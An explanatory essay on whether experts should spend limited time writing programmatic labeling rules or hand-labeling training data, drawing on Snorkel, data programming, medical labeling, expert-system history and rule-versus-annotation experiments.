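# Expert-written rules versus hand labels as a use of scarce expert time in supervising AI training data

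## Labeling by rule and by hand, and how expert time is counted

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples labeled with their correct answers. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a program that reads chest X-rays learns from images that radiologists have read. A company can hire a crowd to label data if any careful adult can supply the answers, but when only a lawyer, a chemist or a doctor can, there is far more data than the experts have time to label.

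An expert can label training data in two ways. She can go through the examples one at a time, or she can write down how she decides, in rules simple enough for a computer to apply, and let the computer label the whole collection. Researchers call the second method programmatic weak supervision, "weak" because the rules make mistakes. The practical question is how to divide limited expert time between the two methods to train the best model.

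### One task, done both ways

Contracts are a convenient example. Under a 1993 European directive, a term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the contract significantly against the consumer. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) marked eight kinds of unfair clause in the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including clauses that limit the provider's liability, force disputes into arbitration or let the provider close an account at will. Of the 12,011 sentences, 1,032 (8.6%) contained such a clause. The collection is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Text to Trust* (2025), which compares ways of adapting language models to it.

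A *hand label* is the correct answer for one example, given by a person who looked at it. Here are three from that collection:

| Clause | Hand label |
|---|---|
| Academia.edu may, at its sole discretion, shut down its site "at any time and without prior notice" | unfair |
| Twitter's services "may change from time to time, at our discretion" | unfair |
| For Microsoft apps acquired outside the United States and Canada, "the laws of that country apply" | fair |

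The labels involve some judgment. Lippi and colleagues graded the Academia.edu clause as clearly unfair and the Twitter clause as only potentially unfair, because the European Court of Justice had not yet ruled on clauses like Twitter's. They counted both grades as unfair when they trained their models.

A *labeling rule* (the literature also says labeling function) is a short program or condition that gives a label to every example it matches and *abstains* on the rest. To abstain is to give no answer at all, which is different from answering "fair". Three rules for the same task might look like this:

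```
Rule 1:  if the clause contains "sole discretion" or "at any time"
             label it UNFAIR
         otherwise abstain

Rule 2:  if the clause contains "terminate" and "without prior notice"
             label it UNFAIR
         otherwise abstain

Rule 3:  if the clause contains "the laws of"
         and also "where you live" or "that country"
             label it FAIR
         otherwise abstain
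```

These rules are illustrations, but "sole discretion" and "any time" are among the word pairs that Lippi and colleagues found most typical of unfair clauses. Rules 1 and 2 both match the Academia.edu clause, and Rule 3 matches the Microsoft one. No rule matches the Twitter clause, because it contains "at our discretion" instead of the "sole discretion" in Rule 1. Rule 1 would also mislabel a clause such as "you may cancel your subscription at any time" in every contract that contains it.

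Experts usually write such rules using a *development set*, a small hand-labeled sample in which they look for useful patterns and test draft rules. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of test tasks for rule-based training, including one on this same collection of contracts. A co-author, a law graduate student, wrote the rules for that task from a development set of 24 examples. The development set for a product-review task had 250 examples.

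### How good a set of rules is

The *coverage* of a rule or set of rules is the share of examples it labels rather than abstaining. *Cheap Learning* (2024), a paper on labeling with little data in social science, defines it this way for a single rule. *Precision* is the share of those labels that are correct. Raising one tends to lower the other. Zhang and colleagues revised an existing set of rules for finding relations between chemicals and proteins in research abstracts, mostly by making the rules stricter. Coverage fell from 86% to 81% and precision rose from 55% to 63%.

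Precision can mislead when one class is far more common than the others. The law student's rules covered every sentence with a precision of 91%, but more than 90% of the sentences were "fair". A useless rule that labeled everything "fair" would have done about as well.

For that reason researchers usually judge trained models by the *F1 score*. Take the unfair clauses alone. Precision is then the share of the clauses flagged as unfair that really are unfair, and recall is the share of all the unfair clauses that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

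F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

on a scale from 0 to 100. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. Flagging every sentence in the contracts gives perfect recall and a precision of 12%, for an F1 of about 22; the best system of Lippi and colleagues reached 81. With several classes, one can work out F1 for each and take the average, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the contracts both labeled 91% of the sentences correctly, yet their average F1 scores were 56 and 35.

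### From rules to a trained model

Several rules may match the same clause and disagree. A *label model* is a statistical model that combines the rules' answers into one label per example. The simplest is majority vote, in which each matching rule gets one vote and ties are broken by some convention, such as a random pick. If Rules 1 and 2 give UNFAIR and Rule 3 gives FAIR, the clause enters the training data as unfair. Under majority vote, a sloppy rule counts as much as a careful one, and two rules that look for nearly the same phrase get two votes. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source system that uses the pattern of agreement among the rules to estimate how far to trust each one. The paper reports that this improved the final models by 5.81% on average over an unweighted combination. It is unclear whether the gain carries over to other tasks, since Zhang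 and colleagues tried four label models and found majority vote among the best two.

The result is a collection of *weak labels*, labels that come from rules and may be wrong. The *end model* is the model that is trained on them and then put to use. It can label any document, including those that no rule matches, though *Cheap Learning* notes that a partly labeled collection is sometimes enough for the question at hand. According to *WRENCH* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, the common practice is to train the end model only on examples that received at least one label from a rule.

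It can do so because matched examples contain more than the phrases that triggered the match. Suppose that clauses with "sole discretion" also tend to contain "we may" and "from time to time". A model trained on those clauses can associate these other phrases with unfairness too, and may then label the Twitter clause correctly although every rule abstained on it. Ratner and colleagues give a real case from a task of finding, in medical abstracts, chemicals that cause diseases. All 33 of their rules abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the neural network trained on the rules' labels correctly identified the causal claim.

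On that task, the end model improved on the label model alone, raising recall from 30 to 54 and F1 from 39 to 45. But on a task of finding married couples in news articles, recall did not improve and F1 fell from 57 to 54.

A second reason to train an end model is that the rules sometimes rely on data that will not be available when the model is in use. In one Snorkel project, the rules used radiologists' written reports, and the end model learned from the accompanying X-ray images, so it could label images that had no report.

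### Ten hours of expert time

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an expert has 10 hours to spend on labeling 100,000 documents, each of which needs one label and may be as short as a single clause. She can label a document by hand in one minute or write a rule in 30 minutes. Ten of her rules together reach a coverage of 60% and a precision of 85%.

| | All 10 hours on hand labels | 5 hours on ten rules |
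|---|---|---|
| Labels | 600 | 60,000 |
| Wrong labels | 0 (assumed) | 9,000 |
| Documents without a label | 99,400 | 40,000 |
| Expert hours left | 0 | 5 |

The five hours that remain in the second column would buy 300 hand labels, if the expert had nothing else to do with them.

Neither column is obviously better. The 600 hand labels are clean, but there are few of them, especially for unfair clauses. If unfair clauses were as rare as in the contracts of Lippi and colleagues, a random sample of 600 clauses would include about 52 unfair ones, about two of them arbitration clauses. The rules yield a hundred times as many labels for half the hours, but 15% of those labels are wrong.

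Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, put the choice in terms that fit the example. The expert has one budget, and each hand label and each rule has a price in the same units. Here the budget is 600 minutes, a label costs 1 and a rule costs 30, so a rule has to be worth more than thirty hand labels to earn its place. (In their own experiments the price of a rule is the price of judging one that a computer has proposed, which ought to be lower than the price of writing one.)

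Measured results are roughly in line with the 60% coverage and 85% precision assumed here. Zhang and colleagues report 58% and 81% for a task of sorting bank customers' queries, and 63% and 70% for the product reviews. But the banking task has 77 classes and took 209 rules, so assuming that ten rules could reach 60% and 85% would be generous there. The assumption is more plausible for a simple choice between fair and unfair. The time needed for a hand label varies at least as much. Crowd workers needed about ten seconds to say whether a news sentence described a married couple. For an enlarged version of the contract collection, with 21,063 sentences, *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020) describes four legal experts analyzing the documents gradually over eighteen months.

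### What counts as expert time

The 30 minutes per rule in the example pay for drafting and revising. A full account of what rules cost the expert is longer:

- Learning to write rules. A lawyer who has never written one has to find out what makes a good one and how to test it. Participants in a user study of Snorkel sat through a seven-hour day of instruction. An expert pays this once and can spread it over later projects, but in a single ten-hour project it would swallow most of the budget.
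- Labeling the development set. At a minute each, 24 examples take under half an hour, and 250 take more than four hours, nearly all the time the rules were supposed to save. The labels are not lost, since they can also go into training.
- Writing. Much of the time goes into finding ideas. Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, say that the work can be slow even for experts in the subject, who often have to look through a considerable amount of data before they know what to write.
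- Revising. First drafts contain errors that are obvious only afterwards. In the chemical rules that Zhang and colleagues reworked, the keyword "not" also matched "notable", and they put spaces around it. They dropped a rule that looked for "induce", because the word was too general, and brought in a doctoral student in neuroscience for advice on the rest.
- Checking. Somebody has to label a sample by hand to learn how often the rules are wrong. Choosing the settings of the end model takes more hand labels, unless one is willing to guess.

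Hand labeling also takes time beyond the labeling itself. Labelers need written guidelines, and hard cases need a second look. The eighteen months spent on the enlarged contract collection included some follow-up review. Part of this work also helps with writing rules, since some of the contract guidelines are already close to rules. For example, a clause is potentially unfair if it lets the provider terminate for stated reasons, and clearly unfair if it lets the provider terminate at any time without a reason. Other guidelines would be hard to turn into a search phrase. A clause that sends all disputes to a distant court may be acceptable if the next paragraph exempts consumers whose own law lets them sue at home, and a rule applied to one clause at a time would miss that exemption.

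### Where researchers disagree

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, argue for rules because a fixed number of them, applied to more and more unlabeled data, can be as useful as a growing number of hand labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, argue for hand labels because rule-based methods need clean labels anyway to choose a model's settings, and training directly on those labels usually gives a better model. Karamanolakis and colleagues call the choice an open question and argue for a mixture in which the expert judges both rules and individual examples within one budget.

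The two sides disagree about the crossover point, the number of hand labels at which training on them alone does as well as training that uses the rules. They also disagree about whether more data can make up for wrong labels. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) points out that rules may be biased in more systematic ways than human annotators, and an error that recurs on every clause of a certain kind does not average out as random errors might. The example also assumes the 85%, whereas in a real project an expert would have to spend part of the ten hours measuring it.

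## The case for rules

The best-known advocates of rules are Alexander Ratner, Stephen Bach, Christopher Ré and their colleagues, who built Snorkel at Stanford University. They begin by arguing that an hour spent on rules produces more labels as the collection grows, while an hour of hand labeling produces the same number whatever the collection's size. In the ten-hour example, five hours of rule writing produced 60,000 weak labels from 100,000 documents. With a million similar documents, the same five hours would produce 600,000.

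Many of those labels are wrong (15% in the example). According to the argument, a model can still learn from them, and its error falls with more data at the same rate as it would with clean labels.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

The method Ratner and colleagues proposed in 2016 begins by estimating how accurate each rule is, without using any hand labels. A simplified example shows how. Suppose there are two equally common classes and three rules whose mistakes are unrelated. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong. If rule A is right 90% of the time and rule B 80%, they agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the examples that both label. If rule C is right 70% of the time, A and C agree on 66%, and B and C on 62%. One can measure these three percentages without knowing any correct answers. Only one set of accuracies above 50% produces them, so one can work backwards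 to 90, 80 and 70.

The label model then turns the rules' outputs into a probability for each example, and the end model trains on the probabilities. A clause that is 80% likely to be unfair counts as 0.8 of an unfair example and 0.2 of a fair one. Unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, while the wording associated with unfair clauses keeps recurring.

How much data does this take? With hand labels, halving a model's error ordinarily takes about four times as many labels. In symbols, the number of labels grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error aimed for, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, rules have the same asymptotic scaling, but in the number of unlabeled examples. The number of rules stays fixed. In the simplest version of the theorem, the collection has to be at least this large:

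|S| ≥ (356 / ε²) × log(m / 3ε)

Here |S| is the number of unlabeled examples and m is the number of rules. On average, the trained model's loss (the penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions that training tries to reduce) is then at most χ + ε/(27ρ) above the lowest possible loss. ρ measures how strongly training favors simple models, and χ is the error that the training procedure contributes. With 2,000 rules, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number of unlabeled examples required from about 313,000 to about 1.35 million, without adding to the expert's work.

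### The conditions

The theorem assumes that each rule labels between 30% and 50% of all examples and is right on 80% to 90% of those it labels. Ratner and colleagues call these ranges arbitrary, though roughly in line with their experience. But in two of the paper's four applications, all the rules together covered less than 30% of the examples, so no single rule could have reached that level. Forty rules covered 29% in a news task, and seven rules covered 8% in a task on genes and drugs. A general formula in the appendix allows lower coverage, but the amount of data it requires grows with the inverse square of the lowest coverage. Rules that each cover 3% would need about a hundred times as many examples as rules that each cover 30%.

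The theorem also assumes at least 2,000 rules. Ratner and colleagues chose that number for simplicity, but their general condition still requires about 1,900 rules of the assumed quality. Even if every rule covered half the data and was right 90% of the time, the condition would require nearly 400. Real projects use far fewer, and most of the Snorkel tasks had between 11 and 33. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a project with a dozen rules may still improve with more data in the same way, though the theorem does not prove that it will.

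The rules' mistakes also have to fit the statistical model. The simple version assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the rules err independently of one another. Independence is unlikely if one person wrote several rules that look for similar phrases. A second theorem in the paper relaxes both assumptions and keeps the 1/ε² growth, provided that the expert declares which rules depend on each other.

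The most demanding condition is that once every rule's output is known, the rest of the example contains no further information about the correct label. Rule 1's mistake about canceling a subscription breaks this condition, because the words "you may cancel" show that the clause favors the consumer. An end model can learn the mistake.

If the condition held exactly, the wording of a sentence that no rule matches, such as the one about magnesium and myasthenia gravis, would not help the end model predict the answer. That would also remove one of the attractions of end models.

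The theorem therefore explains why a fixed set of rules might keep improving a model, but only experiments can show whether it does so in practice. Ratner and colleagues added unlabeled documents to three of their tasks without changing the rules, and scores rose on all three. In the task with the most documents, extracting patients' pain levels from clinical notes, going from 100 to 50,000 documents raised F1 by 8.1 points, a substantial gain that took no extra expert time. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best where unlabeled data are plentiful, which is not always the case.

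### Rules against thousands of hand labels

The 2019 Snorkel paper also compares models trained on rules with models trained on large hand-labeled sets, which had taken weeks or months to assemble. Three of the comparisons involve rules that people wrote:

| Task | Rules | Training examples | Score with rules | Score with hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that cause diseases (F1) | 33 | 8,272 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
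| Married couples in the news (F1) | 11 | 22,195 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (AUC) | 18 | 3,851 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

AUC is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a randomly chosen abnormal image above a randomly chosen normal one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Across these three tasks and a fourth, Ratner and colleagues report an average shortfall of 3.6% against hand labels. The fourth task has little bearing on expert rules because it used 102 crowd workers' ratings of tweets about the weather in place of written rules.

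The strongest result is for married couples, where eleven rules did as well as hand labels for the whole training set. At the ten seconds per label that crowd workers needed, one person would take about 62 hours to produce those 22,195 labels.

But the system relied on other human input besides the eleven rules. Some of the rules looked up couples in DBpedia, a public database extracted from Wikipedia. Ratner and colleagues also chose the end model's settings with a development set, which for this task had 2,796 labeled examples, or nearly eight hours of labeling at the same speed. On the chemical task, some rules used a curated database of chemical effects, but the rules that only matched text patterns still scored 42.3, against 45.3 for the full set.

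The model trained with rules came close to the one trained on hand labels, with an F1 of 45 against 47, but both scores are low, and neither model would be reliable enough to use unchecked.

### Labeling images through their reports

An expert can easily write a rule about the phrase "sole discretion", but writing one about the pixels of an X-ray is much harder. Rules suited to text may not carry over to tasks such as marking out objects in images, according to *AutoWS-Bench-101* (Roberts, Li and colleagues, 2022), which tests methods that generate rules automatically.

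Rules can get around this problem by using the radiologists' reports, as in the Snorkel project on X-rays. A rule might search a report for a word beginning with "pneumo" and, if it finds one, label the X-ray as abnormal.

Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, tested this on four medical tasks for which they also had large hand-labeled sets. Clinicians wrote an average of 14 rules per task, each about six lines long, and spent less than eight hours on each task. For the hand labels, Dunnmon and colleagues estimated the time from published figures for how long clinicians take to read each kind of image or recording. The total hours below are the product of the reading time and the size of the set:

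| Task | Hand-labeled examples | Reading time each | Total hours | Model trained on rules, compared with hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 50,000 | 1 min 38 s | 1,360 | no significant difference |
| Abnormal knee X-rays | 30,000 | 1 min 26 s | 720 | several points better |
| Bleeding on head CT scans | 4,000 | 6 min 38 s | 440 | no significant difference |
| Seizures on EEG recordings | 30,000 | 12 min 30 s | 6,250 | worse, but level with 3,000 hand labels |

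On average, the models trained on rules came within 1.75 AUC points of those trained on the full hand-labeled sets and beat those trained on a tenth of the hand labels by 10.25 points. Dunnmon and colleagues estimated that the rules saved an average of 96% of labeling time. When they added more unlabeled examples and kept the rules fixed, performance improved on all four tasks, and for chest X-rays it rose about as fast as it did with more hand labels.

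The rules worked best where doctors write predictably. Reports on bleeding or seizures name the condition in much the same way each time, so a simple majority vote of the rules was accurate and covered nearly all the reports. Chest and knee X-rays can show many different problems, and the rules for them were accurate but missed more cases. Dunnmon and colleagues trained a text model on the rules' labels to catch the cases the rules missed.

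The 96% is an estimate, since nobody timed the hand labeling, but it is plausible. The eight hours spent writing rules is under 2% of the total reading time for each of the four sets. The development sets took additional expert time, because each contained several hundred hand-labeled examples. Three hundred chest X-rays would take about eight hours to read, as long as writing the rules, and three hundred EEG recordings would take more than 60. Dunnmon and colleagues describe each of the full sets as "physician-years" of work, which fits the EEG set, but by their own reading times the head CT set would take about eleven working weeks.

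A larger caveat is that radiologists and neurologists had already read every scan and written reports as part of ordinary care, and the rules turned those reports into labels. Someone labeling by hand could have used the same reports, and reading a short report may well be quicker than reading a CT scan. So the comparison probably overstates how much expert time the rules save when good reports are available, and the approach does not work at all when there are none.

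### Changing the definition

Ratner and colleagues designed their method partly for projects whose labeling specifications change. They later reported that research laboratories and large technology companies often revised their class definitions mid-project and had to relabel their data.

In the contract example, suppose the European Court of Justice ruled that a provider may change its services at its own discretion, which would make clauses like Twitter's fair. An expert using rules could add one for such clauses in perhaps half an hour and rerun all the rules on 100,000 documents. An expert with 600 hand labels would have to go back through them, which could take up to another ten hours.

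If the expert notices that Rule 1 mislabels clauses that let the consumer cancel at any time, she can add an exception and correct all of those labels at once. Anyone can also read the rule to see why a clause received its label, whereas a hand label usually comes without a reason.

Dunnmon and colleagues found that rules can also carry over between tasks. Their clinicians used six of the same rules for chest and knee X-rays. The paper's 2019 preprint claims more broadly that rules make it quick to modify a training set or move it to a new labeling scheme.

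This argument is good, but it rests mostly on reasoning, and the advantage is smaller than it first appears. When a definition changes, the expert also has to relabel the development set by hand before she can test the edited rules. A careless edit can spoil thousands of labels as quickly as a good one repairs them. Careful hand labeling can also allow for some changes in advance. Lippi and colleagues used two grades of unfairness, so a project that decided to count only the clear cases could reuse their labels without rereading the contracts.

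### The Snorkel user study

All of these comparisons involve finished systems, often with rules written by the people who invented the method. They don't directly test whether a newcomer gets a better model from a few hours of writing rules than from the same hours of labeling. In an early, informal test in 2016, a handful of bioinformatics researchers wrote rules for finding disease names in text. In under eight hours they had a model within 10 F1 points of one trained on hand labels.

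Ratner and colleagues followed this with a formal study, first published in 2017. They invited 15 researchers, chosen from 33 team applications, to a two-day workshop. The participants had their own biomedical projects and little or no experience with Snorkel. All could program in Python, and six had little or no background in machine learning.

The first day consisted of seven hours of classroom instruction with four tutorials, including 2.5 hours in total for writing rules. The task was to find married couples in news articles. Ratner and colleagues excluded one participant for declining to write any rules, which left 14.

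Ratner and colleagues simulated the hand-labeling baseline using labels they had already bought from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At ten seconds per label, a person who skipped the instruction and labeled for all seven hours would produce about 2,500 labels, so they drew 15 random samples of that size and trained a model on each.

| F1 score | 14 participants' rules | 15 samples of 2,500 crowd labels |
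|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Lowest | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Highest | 48.7 | 29.5 |

The mean score with rules was 45.5% higher, and eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the baseline. The other six would have scored higher, on average, by labeling. When Ratner and colleagues repeated the baseline with 55 samples, its mean rose slightly to 22.5 and its best score to 34.1. Their own rules for the task scored 54.2.

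The participants needed very little code. The median participant wrote ten rules, and the median rule was two lines long. Most of the rules searched for words or short patterns.

The large spread in scores seems to come from differences in rule-writing skill. The lowest-scoring participants tended to write few rules for recognizing couples who were not married, a case people find harder to describe. The best participants had one or two broad rules for those cases and several fairly accurate rules for married couples. Experience with text mining did not help. When Ratner and colleagues pooled all 125 rules from the participants and corrected for the overlap between them, the label model scored 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's rules alone.

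Ratner and colleagues say that experts in the study built models "2.8× faster" with rules than with seven hours of hand labeling. They do not show the calculation, but seven hours divided by the 2.5 hours spent writing rules is exactly 2.8. If the figure comes from that division, it leaves out the time spent on instruction. With instruction included, both methods took seven hours, though rules gave a better average score.

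The 2.5 hours may be the fairer figure for an expert who is already trained. Even then, the 2.8 figure does not compare how long each method takes to reach the same score, as a measure of speed usually would.

There are also several reasons to be careful about applying the scores to scarce experts:

- The task did not need an expert. Any careful adult can tell whether a sentence describes a married couple, and a degree in biology does not help. The comparison was therefore between scientists who could program and crowd workers, on a task where labels are unusually cheap. At the published reading times, a clinician could label about 260 chest X-rays in seven hours, or 34 EEG recordings. This would favor rules, unless the rules are also slower to write in such fields.
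- The crowd labels may have been better than one person's. Three workers labeled each example, and the majority decided. If the ten seconds refer to one worker, each baseline model had the benefit of about 21 hours of work.
- The baseline labels were a random sample. Only about 8% of the pairs in the training data were married, so 2,500 random labels would include roughly 200 positive examples. Active learning, in which the model chooses the examples to label next, might have found more of them in the same time.
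- It was one task. A good rule for marriages can look for "wife" or "husband", and many expert judgments have no such giveaway words.
- The end model was a recurrent neural network typical of 2017. Language models that have already learned from large amounts of text usually need fewer labels, which may narrow the gap or close it.

The 2017 study by Ratner and colleagues is best read as evidence that beginners can write useful rules in an afternoon, since the people it timed were not specialists in the task. Dunnmon and colleagues had specialists write the rules, but estimated how long hand labeling would have taken instead of timing it. Zhang and colleagues compared rules with hand labels again in 2025 on more realistic tasks. To find out which is the better use of expert hours, a study would need to time the same specialists at both jobs, on a task that requires their training.

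## The case for hand labels

A lawyer can usually tell within a minute whether a clause is unfair. Writing down the rule she followed, in terms a computer could apply, may take her half an hour, and the rule may then give a different answer from hers on the next contract. Unlike a hand label, a labeling rule requires her to explain how she judges, which people are often bad at.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

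The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, or while believing an entirely wrong explanation. Polanyi argued that expert recognition works the same way. Medical students can memorize the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs many years of practice to classify new insects. Everyone recognizes familiar faces, yet almost any description of a face would fit millions of other people.

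He also described experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. A labeling rule that an expert writes from introspection can go wrong in the same way, because it records what she thinks she looks for. She can test a draft rule against a development set, but she has to label those examples by hand first.

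Polanyi noted that definitions of things in the world ultimately depend on pointing at examples and leaving the learner to work out what they have in common. In hand labeling, the expert points by marking clauses as unfair, for example, and the model has to find the pattern.

Rules can still be useful. Polanyi accepted that careful study can reveal some of a skill's hidden elements, though never all of them. A labeling rule needs to capture only part of what the expert knows, since it can abstain on everything else. "Sole discretion" is a good clue that a lawyer can easily state. Rules are hardest to write when the judgment depends on how something looks, as with X-rays. Dunnmon and colleagues' rules worked there because radiologists had already looked at the images and written down their conclusions.

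### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning with hand-written rules, ran into the same difficulty decades before Snorkel. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems, and the field came to call it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

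*Knowledge Engineering*, a 1984 book chapter by members of the teams behind DENDRAL, a chemistry program, and MYCIN, which advised on infectious diseases, describes why writing expert rules took so long. Experts seldom entered rules on their own. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the expert, turned the answers into rules, reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until something else failed, and the cycle repeated. The MYCIN team saw this slow cycle as one of the key problems in building an expert system. Before it could begin, the expert had to organize the subject into concepts that a program could use, which was even harder.

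The rules look simple. In one from 1974, if an organism from a blood culture is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. The team had assumed that an expert could add such a rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules, mainly to decide how certain the new one was. Sometimes they also had to understand how the program would use the rule.

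Programmatic weak supervision avoids part of this trouble. The label model estimates how far to trust each rule, so the expert does not have to estimate that herself. She still has to find the concepts and repeatedly draft, test and revise the rules. The MYCIN team also mentioned that programs could learn from large stores of recorded cases, such as hospital records, which would make much of the interviewing unnecessary. They had not tried this on MYCIN.

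### Eleven students against a learning program

Two experiments at Johns Hopkins University compared rule writing with learning from labeled examples. In both, the task was to mark base noun phrases, which are noun phrases that contain no smaller noun phrase. "New York Friday" contains two, "New York" and "Friday", while "about $5" is one. The correct answers came from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of hand-annotated English text.

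In *Man vs. Machine*, Brill and Ngai (1999) set the task as homework for 11 students in an introductory course. The students wrote rules that matched patterns of words and parts of speech. A typical rule bracketed a determiner (such as "the") followed by any number of adjectives and at least one noun, if a verb came next. Each student had 25,000 words of text with the correct answers, and software that color-coded the phrases their rules had found, missed or marked wrongly. The students spent about six hours on average and finished with between 16 and 61 rules each.

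| | Text with correct answers | F1 on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Three best students | 25,000 words | 88.0 to 88.4 |
| Weakest student | 25,000 words | 80.6 |
| Learning program | 25,000 words | 89.0 |
| Learning program | 200,000 words | 92.0 |

The best students came within about a point of a program that had learned from the same text, at a labor cost that Brill and Ngai put at roughly $40. Brill and Ngai had expected the students to match or beat the program. The students fell short, but they were novices and, by Brill and Ngai's account, among the less motivated in the class.

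The program gained its lead on rare patterns. On kinds of phrase that appeared fewer than six times in the training text, it found 62.8% and the three best students found 54.8%. On more common kinds, the program found 93.7% and the students 93.5%. A program can learn hundreds of rules that each fix a handful of cases, and this one learned 500 from the full collection. Writing that many by hand is tedious, and none of the students did it. Where rare cases matter, as with arbitration clauses in contracts, this would be a serious weakness of hand-written rules.

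The students did better than the program in one respect. The test text contained many sentences with two numbers joined by "to", as when a share falls by some amount to a new price, but the training text had none. The program bracketed both numbers and the "to" as a single phrase, a mistake no student made.

Half of the students' time brought little. On average they had reached 90% of their final performance by the midpoint.

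### The same hours, spent both ways

Brill and Ngai did not count the effort that went into producing the 25,000 words of correct answers. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky (2000) set out to compare the two approaches using the same amount of human time for each.

Seven graduate students in computer science labeled sentences. None had formal training in linguistics, and two were not native speakers of English. They first practiced for about 15 minutes on average, marking sentences and then seeing the Treebank's answer. They then labeled ten batches of 50 sentences that a program had chosen by active learning.

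The program chose each batch in four steps:

1. It trained three models on different parts of the sentences labeled so far, starting from 100 sentences with Treebank answers.
2. It ran all three models on the unlabeled sentences.
3. It measured how much the models disagreed on each sentence.
4. It sent the 50 sentences with the most disagreement to the labeler.

The measure of disagreement for a sentence e was

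D(e) = ½ × Σ (1 − F1(Mᵢ(e), Mⱼ(e)))

where Mᵢ(e) is the set of phrases that model i marks in the sentence, F1 runs from 0 to 1, and the sum counts every pair of models twice, hence the half. If all three models mark the same phrases, D is 0. If two agree completely and the third matches each of them with an F1 of 0.5, D is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In a simulation that used the Treebank's own answers as labels, choosing sentences by disagreement roughly halved the data needed for a given score, compared with labeling sentences in order.

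A batch took 17 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per sentence, so the ten batches took just under three hours. At that pace, a person would need nearly six hours to label the roughly 1,000 sentences that Brill and Ngai gave their students, about as long as the students spent writing rules.

In the other group, 17 advanced computer science students wrote rules. They had the same 100 Treebank sentences to guide them and to test their rules on. They worked for 1.5 to 9 hours, five on average. The software saved every change, so Ngai and Yarowsky could work out each person's score at any point.

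Ngai and Yarowsky deliberately favored the rule writers by comparing only the best six of the 17, all native speakers, with all seven labelers. Models trained on the labelers' work still scored higher. After 100 minutes of work, the difference was significant at P < 0.02, meaning that a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 50 if the methods were equally good. It remained significant at P < 0.05 up to at least 2.5 hours. Beyond that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion, although the labelers' average was higher throughout.

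The labelers' own accuracy seems to have limited their models. At the end, each labeled 100 test sentences, and their agreement with the Treebank ranged from an F1 of 83.9 to 92.9. Each model scored close to the person who had trained it. Careless labelers made worse models per sentence but worked faster, so they did much better when Ngai and Yarowsky compared scores per minute.

### What each method costs

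Ngai and Yarowsky also converted time into money:

Cost(M, T) = IDC + S₀ × AC + T × (LC + MC)

M is the method and T is the number of hours worked. IDC is the cost of building the software, S₀ is the number of sentences with reliable answers that both groups start with, and AC is the price of each of those sentences. LC is the hourly wage and MC is the hourly cost of computing. The second term has to be a product for the units to make sense. They treated the software as already paid for, set S₀ to 100 and left AC as an unknown, x.

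| | Labeling | Rule writing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting sentences | 100 at x each | 100 at x each |
| Wage per hour | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Computing per hour | $0.24 | $0.12 |
| Five hours of work, without the starting sentences | $61.20 | $60.60 |

With these figures the two methods cost almost the same per hour, so whichever gives the better model in a given time is also better value for money. Different wages would change the result. Ngai and Yarowsky expected people who can write rules to cost more, which would widen the gap in favor of labels. When the same scarce expert would do either job, her wage doesn't affect the comparison and only her hours matter.

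The unknown x also applies to rules. Both groups needed 100 reliable answers before they could start, and Ngai and Yarowsky thought those answers would probably cost more than ordinary labels in a new language or field.

### Why labels might last longer

Ngai and Yarowsky gave five practical reasons for preferring hand labels over expert-written rules. Some apply less to rules that label training data than to the rules in their experiment.

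Labels from several people can go into one larger collection, but it is hard for one rule writer to build on another's list. In the rule-writing experiment, each rule changed the output of the rules before it, so the order mattered. Labeling rules vote separately, so they are far easier to pool, and in the Snorkel user study the pooled rules did better than any one participant's. Pooling labels makes them less consistent, though, because people who agree with the Treebank to different degrees will label similar sentences differently.

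Rule lists also become hard to extend. A labeler can spend months making self-contained decisions, while a rule writer has to remember how each new rule will affect the old ones. Brill and Ngai were more optimistic the year before, writing that a person adding a rule to the end of a list need not worry about the earlier ones. The MYCIN team's experience supports the more cautious view. Labeling rules interact less, though near-duplicates still distort a majority vote.

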